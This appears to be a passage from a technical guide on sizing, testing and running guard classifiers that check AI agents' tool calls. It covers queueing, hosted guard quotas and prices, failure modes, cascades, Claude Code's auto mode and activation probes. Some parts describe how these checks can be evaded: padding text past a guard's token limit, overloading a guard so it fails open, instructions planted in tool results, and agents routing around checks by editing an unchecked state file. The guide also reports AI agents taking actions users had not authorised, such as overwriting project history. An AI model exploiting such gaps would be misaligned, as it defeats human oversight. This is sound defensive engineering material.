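This is how much the probability varies, on average, between histories that lead to the same call. Suppose the policy requires a customer's confirmation before a refund, and 80% of identical refund calls follow one. A guard with the full history could get every case right. A guard with only the call can do no better than estimate 0.8 every time, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16. If it has to either pass or block the call, it will be wrong at least 20% of the time.

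Removing the rules can also make a guard perform worse. In another test, Kang and colleagues took the written policy out of the prompt, left only a checklist generated from it, and required the guard to block a call if any item was unmet. The completion rate on tasks that required a change fell from 44.2% to 28.8%, and the share of blocked calls rose from 44.1% to 60.1%. At Uber, researchers replaced a general description of the agent with a refined list of permitted requests and answers, which cut the miss rate from 25.0% to 4.7% without raising the false-block rate. The benchmark's labels come from the same list, which favours the guard, but the refinements also helped on parts of the benchmark that the researchers had not used to make them. Since a server can cache shared rules, an operator who wants to shorten prompts should usually cut the rules last.

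When Kang and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.4 guard with GPT-5.4-mini, the cost of a trial fell by about 13%, but the guard's benefit halved. The share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials was 46% without a guard, 58% with GPT-5.4, and 52% with GPT-5.4-mini. With only 50 tasks, the difference between the two guards is three tasks.

The value of reasoning is harder to judge. On agent steps derived from AgentDojo, Zheng and colleagues found an F1 score of 26.1 for Llama Guard 3 and 93.0 for StepGuard. On steps from openly harmful tasks, Llama Guard 3 scored higher, with 82.3 to StepGuard's 75.2. The two models differ in both training and answer length, so the gap doesn't show what reasoning contributes. Longer answers don't always score higher, either. ShieldAgent-THU gave the longest answers of the three guards in the timing test but scored only 61.2 on the AgentDojo steps, behind TS-Guard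 at 83.5. An operator would need to run the same model on the same transcripts with and without reasoning to find out whether it is worth the time.

### How to test a guard

The operator should test the guard on its own transcripts and on the hardware that it plans to use.

1. **Replay real transcripts.** Take a random sample of logged sessions, remove personal data, and rebuild the exact prompt for each check. Keep the checks in order, with realistic gaps between them, so that the cache behaves as it would in production. Replaying the same few sessions repeatedly would fill the cache with their text and make the guard look too fast.

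2. **Time the whole check.** Start the clock when the agent sends the request and stop it when the agent can act on the verdict. Record the queueing time, the time to the first token and the total time on the server as well. A long wait for the first token once the request has left the queue points to prefill, and a long gap after it points to decoding. The difference between the agent's total and the server's total is mostly network time.

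3. **Raise the load in steps.** Start at about 5 checks per second on one machine, then move to 10, 20 and so on until the guard misses its time limit. Send requests at the planned rate even if earlier ones have not finished. If the test waits for each verdict before sending the next request, a slow guard will reduce its own load and hide the queue.

4. **Record the P50, P90 and P99 at every step.** The P50 is the median. Ten minutes at 5 checks per second gives 3,000 checks, of which only 30 are slower than the P99, so shorter tests give unreliable figures. The P99 matters more in an agent than in a chatbot because each run has many checks. If delays are independent, 9.6% of runs with 10 inline checks will have at least one that is slower than the P99. Count timeouts and rejected prompts separately, since leaving them out would make an overloaded guard look faster. The highest load that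 stays within the limit is the figure needed to work out the number of machines.

5. **Test long inputs separately.** Group prompts by length, for example around 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and repeat the load test for each group. Run each group once with an empty cache and once with a warm one. Then mix the lengths in their real proportions to see whether a few long prompts delay the short ones.

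6. **Score the verdicts from the same test.** Include harmful and harmless actions with verified labels, and calculate the miss rate and false-block rate for each length group. Repeat this after any change to the model, the prompt order, the length limit or the amount of reasoning. Include enough harmless refunds to show whether a faster guard has simply started to block them all.

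## Size the guard for peak load

An inline check that arrives in the busiest hour can't wait for a quieter one, so the operator has to size the guard for the peak. The retailer's agent receives 20,000 instructions in its busiest hour, or 5.56 per second, and each produces 22 checks on average:

5.56 × 22 = 122 checks per second

The daily average is 51 per second, so an operator who planned from the daily total would buy less than half the capacity it needs at peak.

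### From checks to accelerators

Uber's one-token guard kept its P99 latency below 100 milliseconds on one accelerator at loads under 30 checks per second. Planning for 25 checks per second on each accelerator leaves a small margin. At that rate, the retailer needs 5 accelerators to handle 122 checks per second (122 ÷ 25 = 4.9). A chatbot with the same traffic produces 11 checks per second and needs 1 accelerator.

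Five accelerators leave no spare capacity for bursts or breakdowns. Some minutes in the busiest hour are busier than its average, and if one machine fails, the other four each receive about 31 checks per second, which puts the P99 over the limit. For Model Armor, a guard it hosts for customers, Google Cloud suggests a buffer of 20% to 30% above the expected peak. With a 30% buffer, the retailer should plan for 159 checks per second, which takes 7 accelerators, or 8 with a spare. The chatbot still needs only one accelerator and a spare.

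A spare in the same building doesn't help if the whole site goes down. Pal and colleagues send each check only to healthy machines in its own region, so a broken machine reduces capacity there without stopping the others. If a whole region fails, the application can switch to another, but that region must be able to handle all the checks at peak. The retailer would therefore need at least 7 accelerators in each of two regions.

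The 25 checks per second is the least certain figure in this calculation, because Uber's prompts are shorter and share more of their text than the retailer's call checks. The call checks average 4,750 tokens if they include the full history. At peak, the guard would process about 264,000 tokens per second for the call checks alone, or 28,000 with a perfect prefix cache. If the longer prompts cut the safe rate to 10 checks per second, the retailer would need 16 accelerators and a spare. The retailer should replace the 25 with the result of its own load test before it orders any hardware.

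### How many checks are in progress

Little's law gives the average number of checks that are waiting or running at any moment:

checks in progress = arrival rate × average time per check

If each check takes 0.6 seconds, as StepGuard's did, the retailer has 122 × 0.6 = 73 checks in progress at peak. Those checks put 73 steps on hold, and the servers need memory for 73 prompts and the stored work on them. There would be 192 checks in progress at Safety Sentry's 1.57 seconds and 3 at an average of 25 milliseconds.

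The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, as long as checks finish as fast as they arrive over time. An operator can also use it to find a hidden queue. If the retailer's monitoring showed 150 checks in progress at the same arrival rate, the average check would be taking 1.2 seconds, whatever the guard's own timer reported.

Little's law doesn't predict how long a check will take under load, so the operator needs to model the queue or measure the time.

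### Why waiting grows near full utilisation

The simplest model has one server that handles one check at a time, in order of arrival. Checks arrive at random, and the time each needs varies randomly around an average S (in the textbook version, with an exponential distribution). Utilisation, ρ, is the arrival rate multiplied by S. The average time from arrival to verdict is then:

W = S ÷ (1 − ρ)

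The formula follows from Little's law. A new check finds L others ahead of it on average, and each takes S, so W = S + L × S. By Little's law, L is the arrival rate times W, so L × S = ρW. Then W = S + ρW, which gives W = S / (1 − ρ).

For a guard that needs 20 milliseconds per check and can complete 50 per second, the model gives:

| Utilisation | Checks per second | Average time | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
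| 50% | 25 | 40 ms | 184 ms |
| 80% | 40 | 100 ms | 461 ms |
| 90% | 45 | 200 ms | 921 ms |
| 95% | 47.5 | 400 ms | 1.8 s |
| 99% | 49.5 | 2 s | 9.2 s |

Random arrivals come in clumps, and the server clears each clump in the gap that follows. Near full utilisation, hardly any gaps remain. Going from 90% to 95% utilisation adds only 2.5 checks per second but doubles the average time.

The model fits a guard that checks one text at a time, such as ChannelGuard's 5-millisecond phrase comparison. One processor core could handle the retailer's peak of 122 checks per second at 61% utilisation, with each check taking about 13 milliseconds on average, including waiting.

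### Why the measured curve is better for language models

A language model server works on many checks at once. Each pass through the model loads its parameters from memory once for the whole batch, so adding a check to a half-empty batch adds little time. The average S in the formula now varies with how many other checks are in the batch and how long their prompts are.

Uber's results show that the formula can greatly overestimate delay. At 5 checks per second, the median time was 19.4 milliseconds. If the accelerator had handled one check at a time at that speed, 50 checks per second would have meant 97% utilisation and an average time of more than half a second. The measured median at 50 per second was 25 milliseconds.

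Batching lets the guard handle more load before waiting time rises steeply. But once the accelerator runs out of memory or computing power, new checks have to queue, and waiting time can still climb quickly. Pal and colleagues tested only up to 50 checks per second, so their curve doesn't show the load at which that happens.

The operator should choose a time limit, read the highest acceptable rate per accelerator off its own latency curve, and divide the peak load by that rate to get the number of accelerators, rounding up. The choice of percentile can matter as much as the hardware. On Uber's curve, a limit of 100 milliseconds on the P90 allows at least 50 checks per second per accelerator, so 3 accelerators could handle the retailer's peak of 122. Applying the same limit to the P99 requires 5.

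### Slow checks accumulate over a run

With 22 independent checks, the chance that an instruction meets at least one delay beyond the P99 is:

1 − 0.99²² = 20%

In the busiest hour, about 4,000 of the retailer's 20,000 instructions (20%) would be held up at least once, compared with 2% for a chatbot with two checks. To reduce the agent's share to 1%, the retailer would have to keep all but the slowest 0.046% of checks within its time limit. That means meeting the limit at roughly the P99.95, which takes a much longer load test to measure.

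Slow checks, like false blocks, tend to cluster, for example when the guard is busy or a machine is restarting, so the 20% figure is probably too high.

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* gives an idea of how guards affect a whole reply. NVIDIA ran a company-information chatbot on 215 test conversations, first without guards and then with up to three kinds.

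| Guards | Average time | P95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s |
| Content safety on input and output | 1.29 s | 1.38 s |
| Plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s |
| Plus topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s |

All the guards together added 0.53 seconds to the average and 0.69 to the P95. The P95 increase is rough because it depends on the slowest 11 or so conversations. NVIDIA concludes that catching more violations is worth the extra half second, which is reasonable for a single reply. But the two content-safety checks added about 0.19 seconds each, and 22 such checks in sequence would add over 4 seconds to each of the retailer's instructions.

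Uber avoids this problem by setting the guard's time limit as a fixed fraction of the application's total response time. Suppose the retailer's agent and tools need 2 seconds of work before each of the 22 checks in a run, or 44 seconds in total. If the retailer allows its guards 5% of that time, the checks share 2.2 seconds, or 100 milliseconds each.

### Agents load a guard unevenly

The formulas assume that checks arrive independently, but agents send them in bursts. An agent that starts ten subagents at once produces ten handoff checks, and the subagents' first tool calls follow soon after. A guard that can handle the hourly average can still be too slow for these bursts, and a hosted guard may reject requests outright. Classmethod's *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock Guardrails がクロスリージョン推論をサポートしました*, a post on a Japanese engineering blog, reports a test that sent Amazon's guard too many requests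 in parallel, some of which failed even after four retries.

Agents also slow down when the guard does. An agent that is waiting for an inline verdict sends nothing else, so the guard's own delay limits how fast the next check can arrive. Queueing theory calls this a closed system. With N agents that each work for Z seconds between checks and wait W seconds for a verdict, the arrival rate is:

N ÷ (Z + W)

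In an open system, requests arrive at the same rate however slow the server is. The retailer's customers and staff send requests this way because they type new instructions without knowing how busy the guard is.

The retailer has both at once. With 2 seconds of work and 0.6 seconds of waiting per check, a run takes 57 seconds. About 318 runs are in progress at peak, and they send 318 ÷ 2.6 = 122 checks per second. If the guard slows to 2 seconds per check, those runs send only 79 checks per second at first. But each run now takes 88 seconds and new instructions keep arriving, so the number of runs in progress climbs to 489 and the load returns to 122 checks per second.

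If the guard can complete only 100 checks per second, unfinished runs accumulate by about one per second instead of leveling off, adding about 3,600 over the busy hour. An operator who looks only at the arrival rate would see 100 checks arriving and 100 completed each second, and might think the guard was keeping up. The number of runs in progress shows the problem much sooner.

A fixed group of agents that works through a list overnight is a purely closed system. A slow guard makes the job finish later but can't cause an endless backlog, so the operator can size the guard to meet the deadline.

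### Quotas and prices of hosted guards

Developers who rent a guard from a cloud provider don't have to buy accelerators, but the provider limits how many requests each customer may send. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduces InvokeGuardrailChecks, which is meant for agents that often take dozens of steps per request and lets the developer choose which checks to run at each step. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Quotas* gives the service's default limit, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) gives the limit for the older ApplyGuardrail. Google Cloud publishes the limits for Model Armor, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* covers its general content checks and Prompt Shields, which looks for attacks.

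| Service | Default limit | Per second | Retailer's peak compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS InvokeGuardrailChecks | 1,500 requests a minute per account and region | 25 | 4.9 times |
| AWS ApplyGuardrail | 50 requests a second | 50 | 2.4 times |
| Google Model Armor | 1,200 requests a minute per project | 20 | 6.1 times |
| Azure AI Content Safety and Prompt Shields | 1,000 requests per 10 seconds | 100 | 1.2 times |

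The retailer's agent exceeds all of these limits, while a chatbot with the same traffic, at 11 checks per second, stays within them. Google's sizing example is based on the chatbot pattern, with 500 users a minute and two checks each, which comes to 1,200 to 1,300 requests a minute with a buffer. The retailer has only 333 instructions a minute at peak, but with 22 checks each and a 30% buffer, it would need about 9,500 requests a minute.

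Google and Microsoft invite customers to request higher quotas, while AWS raises only the quotas it marks as adjustable. The operator should get any higher limit confirmed before building on the service. Microsoft's overview describes plans for 2024, so its figures may have changed. AWS warns that it may refuse a sudden burst of requests even when the total for the minute is within the limit, which is a particular problem when subagents start together.

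Some guards also have a limit on text length. Google's Model Armor has a limit of 10,000 tokens for its filter for planted instructions and jailbreaks. If a longer text produces no match, the filter reports that it skipped the check. Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepts 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. At 500 tokens per step, a full transcript would reach Microsoft's limit after about 5 steps and Google's after 20.

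Providers also charge for text in different ways. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million each month. AWS charges per text unit of up to 1,000 characters, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) lists $0.15 per 1,000 units for content filters and the same for denied topics. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, each of these filters costs about €0.26 per 1,000 units in the European Sovereign Cloud, and filters based on fixed text patterns are free. Microsoft also bills per 1,000 characters. Turbo360's guide to Azure costs lists $0.38 per 1,000 records, a figure to confirm with Microsoft.

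If each of the retailer's 4.4 million daily checks sends only the newest 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens, Model Armor would cost about $220 a day. One AWS filter would cost $1,320 a day at the US price, and two would cost $2,640. On Model Armor, the ten call checks per instruction would cost a total of $100 a day if each sent only the newest step, and $550 if each also resent all the earlier steps. Neither Google's nor AWS's price list includes a discount for text that the service has already scanned.

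These prices are for fairly general checks. AWS's service for agents looks for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data. It doesn't check whether order 4418 is the one the customer wanted refunded. The retailer would still need its own guard for that, so a hosted service may cover only part of the 122 checks per second.

### What to do when the guard can't keep up

Any guard can receive more checks than it can handle or stop working, so the operator has to decide in advance what the agent does in either case.

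| Choice | What the agent does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Waits for the verdict | Delays spread to every run and outlast the peak |
| Time out | Stops waiting after a set time | The agent still needs a rule for what to do next |
| Fail open | Acts without a verdict | Harmful actions run unchecked |
| Fail closed | Doesn't act | A guard failure stops the service |
| Fall back | Uses a cheaper guard's verdict | The cheaper guard makes more mistakes |

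**Queueing** suits short bursts. It works badly when the guard has little spare capacity, because the backlog takes a long time to clear. Suppose the guard can complete at most 125 checks per second and loses a fifth of that capacity for ten minutes at peak. It falls behind by about 13,300 checks. Once repaired, it has fewer than 3 checks per second to spare, so clearing the backlog at peak load would take 80 minutes. A guard with a capacity of 200 checks per second could lose a fifth and still keep up.

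Timeouts limit the delay, but the operator should check whether they cover the whole check or only part of it. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway, AISIX, that splits text longer than 10,000 characters into pieces and sends them to Microsoft's service one after another. AISIX applies the timeout to each piece and sets no limit on the whole check, so with a 2-second timeout, a 40,000-character text could delay the agent for about 8 seconds. The agent should also cancel a check when it stops waiting for the result, so that the guard doesn't use scarce capacity on verdicts nobody will use.

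Retries after a refusal can make an overload worse. Suppose 122 checks per second reach a guard that can complete 100 and refuses the rest at random. If the agent immediately retries each refused check up to twice, the guard receives about 230 requests per second but still completes only 100. AWS recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay so that the retries don't all arrive at once. For a customer who has used up a per-minute quota on its Bedrock service, AWS advises that the waiting should last a full minute. That delay is acceptable for an overnight audit but too long for an inline check in a support conversation.

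**Failing open** keeps the service running, but in a half-hour guard outage at peak, the retailer's agent would make about 100,000 unchecked tool calls. The damage could be worse than the usual share of harmful calls suggests, because an attacker who notices the policy can try to cause the overload, for example by flooding the agent with long requests. Some products fail open by design. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. In blocking mode it still reports quota problems as errors, so running out of quota is easier to notice than an outage.

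**Failing closed** prevents unchecked actions, but the same half-hour outage would stop about 10,000 new instructions, nearly all of them harmless. It can also interrupt a run after the refund is paid but before the email is sent, so the agent needs to save its state and resume later without issuing the refund again. AISIX fails closed by default, and a developer can change this with one setting.

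Some services leave the choice to the developer's code. AWS's InvokeGuardrailChecks and Model Armor's direct interface only report what they find, and the application has to do the blocking. If the code logs an error from the guard and carries on, the system fails open, even if nobody intended it to. It also fails open if the code blocks only when Model Armor reports a match. Text over the token limit may be marked as skipped instead, so an attacker could pad a document until it is too long to screen.

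**Falling back** to a guard that needs less compute is often the best compromise for low-risk actions, but failing closed is safer for refunds. The phrase comparison could handle the retailer's whole load, though it is weak against reworded attacks. The fallback should run on separate machines, because it will probably fail along with the main guard if they share accelerators.

An operator can combine these choices. The retailer might let a check queue for up to one second, then stop refunds and outgoing emails but send order lookups to the phrase comparison. It could also lower the peak by redesigning the checks so that fewer need an expensive model.

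### Rehearse the overload

A fallback that has never run under load may not work when it is needed. The operator should rehearse the fallback on a copy of the system, with replayed traffic at the peak rate and tools that can't move real money.

1. **Remove one machine.** Confirm that the others stay within the time limit and that the router stops sending checks to the missing one. Then remove a whole region, if the plan depends on a second.

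2. **Slow the guard down.** Add 2 seconds to every verdict. A slow guard can do more harm than a dead one, because connections stay open and runs pile up while every machine still appears healthy.

3. **Refuse some checks.** Return a "too many requests" error for a fifth of them, then for all of them. Measure how many retries the agents send, and confirm that no refund goes through without a verdict.

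4. **Send oversized and simultaneous requests.** Include a text longer than the guard's limit and a run that starts many subagents at once.

5. **Restore the guard at peak load.** Record how long the backlog takes to clear and whether any refund or email happens twice.

In each test, the logs should record passed, blocked, skipped, timed-out and failed checks separately. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that a normal reply from Google's platform doesn't prove that screening took place, because the platform may have skipped it. Comparing the number of requests the guard passed with the number that reached the next system catches this kind of gap. If the payment system received 1,000 refund requests and the guard passed only 990, ten went through unchecked.

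## Reduce the number of expensive inline checks

The retailer's peak of 122 checks per second is based on a guard examining every message, call and result while the agent waits. Most of those checks pass harmless actions. An operator can skip some checks, give others to a cheaper guard, or let the agent continue while the guard works, but each of these savings leaves something unexamined.

### Exempt actions that cannot change anything

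An exempt action uses no guard capacity. Suppose 7 of the retailer's 10 calls per instruction only look up orders, customers or delivery dates. Exempting those calls would cut the checks per instruction from 22 to 15 and the peak load from 122 to 83 checks per second. With a 30% buffer, the retailer would need 5 accelerators instead of 7.

The exemption should cover the call but not its result. In the refund example, the planted instructions arrived in the result of an ordinary order lookup.

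When a lookup is exempt from inline checks, no guard examines what the agent requests, so the agent could read every customer's address when it needs only one. A lookup to an outside server can also leak data, because the web address can contain a card number that whoever runs the site can then read. An exempt call should therefore change nothing and send nothing outside the company. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exempts file reads and text searches but checks web fetches.

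Exemptions that users write for themselves are often too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can.

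### Settle clear cases by fixed rules

Ordinary code can decide some calls without a model. The retailer could block any refund larger than the original payment, and any email to an address that isn't on the customer's account.

Such rules are fast only if code alone can evaluate them. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guards for robots in simulated tasks. AgentSpec, which only matches text and states, added 0.00 seconds per task. The benchmark also classifies RoboGuard and RoboSafe as rule-based, but they added 7.59 and 22.81 seconds because they use a language model to interpret the scene or reason about each action.

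Many security rules are too complex to enforce with simple patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with the product's built-in permission settings. An automated classifier estimated that the settings could cover 16.6% of the rules, but the estimate based on human labels was much lower. A setting can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it can't inspect content, so it can't enforce "never commit secrets".

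Fixed rules still work well as a backstop for a model. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, gives examples. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro block recursive deletes outright, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health stops the classifier from approving Slack messages and emails to other people.

A rule that always permits an action is riskier than one that always blocks it, which can stop legitimate work but can't let an attack through. For example, if the retailer automatically passes refunds under €20 to the original card, nobody checks whether the agent chose the right order.

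### Use a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap guard examines every action and an expensive one examines only those that the cheap guard flags. The average cost per action is:

cost = c₁ + q × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap guard, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and q the share of actions the cheap guard flags. With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 20 and q = 8.5%, the average cost per action is 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7, instead of 20 for the expensive guard alone. If the retailer also exempts its seven lookups, checking the calls for one instruction costs 3 × 2.7 = 8.1 units instead of 10 × 20 = 200.

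Harmful actions are rare, so q is normally close to the cheap guard's false-block rate, but it rises when an attacker sends the agent a lot of suspicious text. If the cheap guard flags everything, the cascade costs 21, slightly more than the expensive guard alone. The operator should therefore give the expensive guard enough capacity to handle more than its usual share of traffic.

A cascade also reduces the average delay, but it does little to speed up the slowest checks. When 8.5% of checks reach the expensive guard, its running time still determines the P99 delay. If flags are independent, 23% of runs with three checked calls and 59% of runs with 10 would wait for the expensive guard at least once.

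The cascade stops a harmful action only if both guards flag it. If the cheap guard misses a share m₁ of harmful actions and the expensive guard misses a share m₂ of those it receives, then:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

The combined miss rate can never be lower than the cheap guard's rate, m₁, because the expensive guard can clear a flagged action but never sees the actions that the cheap guard passed. The expensive guard does reduce false blocks. If the cheap guard flags 8.5% of harmless actions and the expensive one confirms 5% of those flags, the final false-block rate is about 0.4%. The operator should therefore tune the cheap guard to flag generously, even though that raises q.

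### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode combines exemptions, fixed rules and a cascade. It replaces the prompts that ask a user to approve actions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

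| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File reads, searches, code navigation, planning steps, and tools the user has allowed | Run without a classifier |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project | Run without a classifier |
| 3 | Shell commands, web fetches, outside tools, new subagents, and file operations outside the project | Wait for the classifier |

Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project from inline checks because developers can review them later through version control. This exemption is reasonable as long as someone reviews the edits before the edited file runs.

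In tier 3, a fast filter answers with one token and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the input and reasons before it decides. Only the final instruction differs, so the server can reuse nearly all of the cached prompt. The model was Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described the design. Anthropic doesn't give the cost or delay of either stage, so the ratio of 1 to 20 in the example is only an illustration.

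The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. When the classifier also received those messages and the tool results, it did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

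A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but doesn't withhold the text. The classifier also checks handoffs. It can refuse a task when the agent hands it off, but can only attach a warning to what comes back.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and brings in the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

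Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to take data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged. It also cleared about 11% of the flagged harmful actions in the real cases and 4% in the synthetic ones.

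The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, which leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

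### People as an inline check

Auto mode replaced a person, so its error rates should be compared with a person's. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. Most commands are harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users were careless.

For a direct comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

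The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode let 116 commands through, and testers stopped only 6 of those. If these testers had reviewed everything the classifier passed, the total share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

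The gap is large enough that the testers almost certainly did worse than the classifier on these commands, but it may not be as large in other settings. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and a developer with access to a live database might read more carefully. Obviously dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to catch. The article gives no false-block rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, paid for the study and published it when announcing the new default.

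Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

Human approval also takes a lot of staff time. If each of the retailer's 200,000 daily instructions needed one 10-second approval, the reviews would take 556 hours a day, or about 70 people on eight-hour shifts. Vorwerck describes how an engineer at Nuro reduced the need for human approval before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. With fewer prompts, people might also pay more attention to each one, though the tester study didn't examine that. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes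 to live systems.

### What outside tests found

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, which makes the improvement more convincing.

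Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times against each of three Claude models with auto mode, and no attack succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much protection auto mode added. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about such attacks, asked for more independent confirmation.

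Independent tests on harder cases found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for server and deployment work in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones. It exempted 36.8% of all the actions from the classifier because they were edits inside the project. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

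These rates come from deliberately ambiguous requests, so they don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. But they do show that the exemption for project edits can let agents avoid a check. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often achieved the same result by editing a state file, which wasn't checked. The test also predates the changes Anthropic described in August.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode and other guards on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks. The researchers offered each guard calls the task didn't need and weighted them by possible harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while four other systems allowed 8% to 13%. A plain list of the tools each task needed, with no limits on their arguments, allowed 36%. Auto mode would also have permitted every call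 needed for 74 of 581 attacks.

But auto mode reduced task completion only from 92.4% to 89.0%, while the other systems reduced it by 0 to 46 percentage points. The comparison isn't entirely fair to auto mode, because the researchers had to instruct the agent to propose each call, and Anthropic built auto mode for coding rather than banking.

Together, these tests suggest that auto mode is good at catching obviously dangerous commands but poor at judging how much the user authorised. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic describes the classifier as best effort and relies on system isolation and network controls for the real boundary.

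### Classifiers that read the model's activations

A cascade's lightest stage still uses compute on every action, but it can use very little by reusing work that the agent's model has already done. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harm.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

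The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used a probe to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They average its scores over several tokens, so one odd word can't trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and a weighted average of both scores decides whether to stop the reply. The paper compares four designs:

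| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cascade formula explains most of the last saving. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per input, its cascade uses 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so its cascade uses about 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units. This is about an eighth as much, which matches the reduction in the table.

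The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on safety. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts against the probe design and five in 569,000 against the two-classifier cascade. That is too few jailbreaks to show that the probe design is safer. The refusal rate was measured over a month when the system scored live traffic without blocking it.

An operator also needs access to the model's activations, which it generally doesn't have when it rents a model from another company. And these tests covered conversations about weapons, not tool calls.

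Later work on agents is less encouraging. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gave a small Qwen model planted instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark and used the model's activations to predict whether it would carry them out. One probe scored a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one 92% of the time. Yet it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt when its threshold was set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

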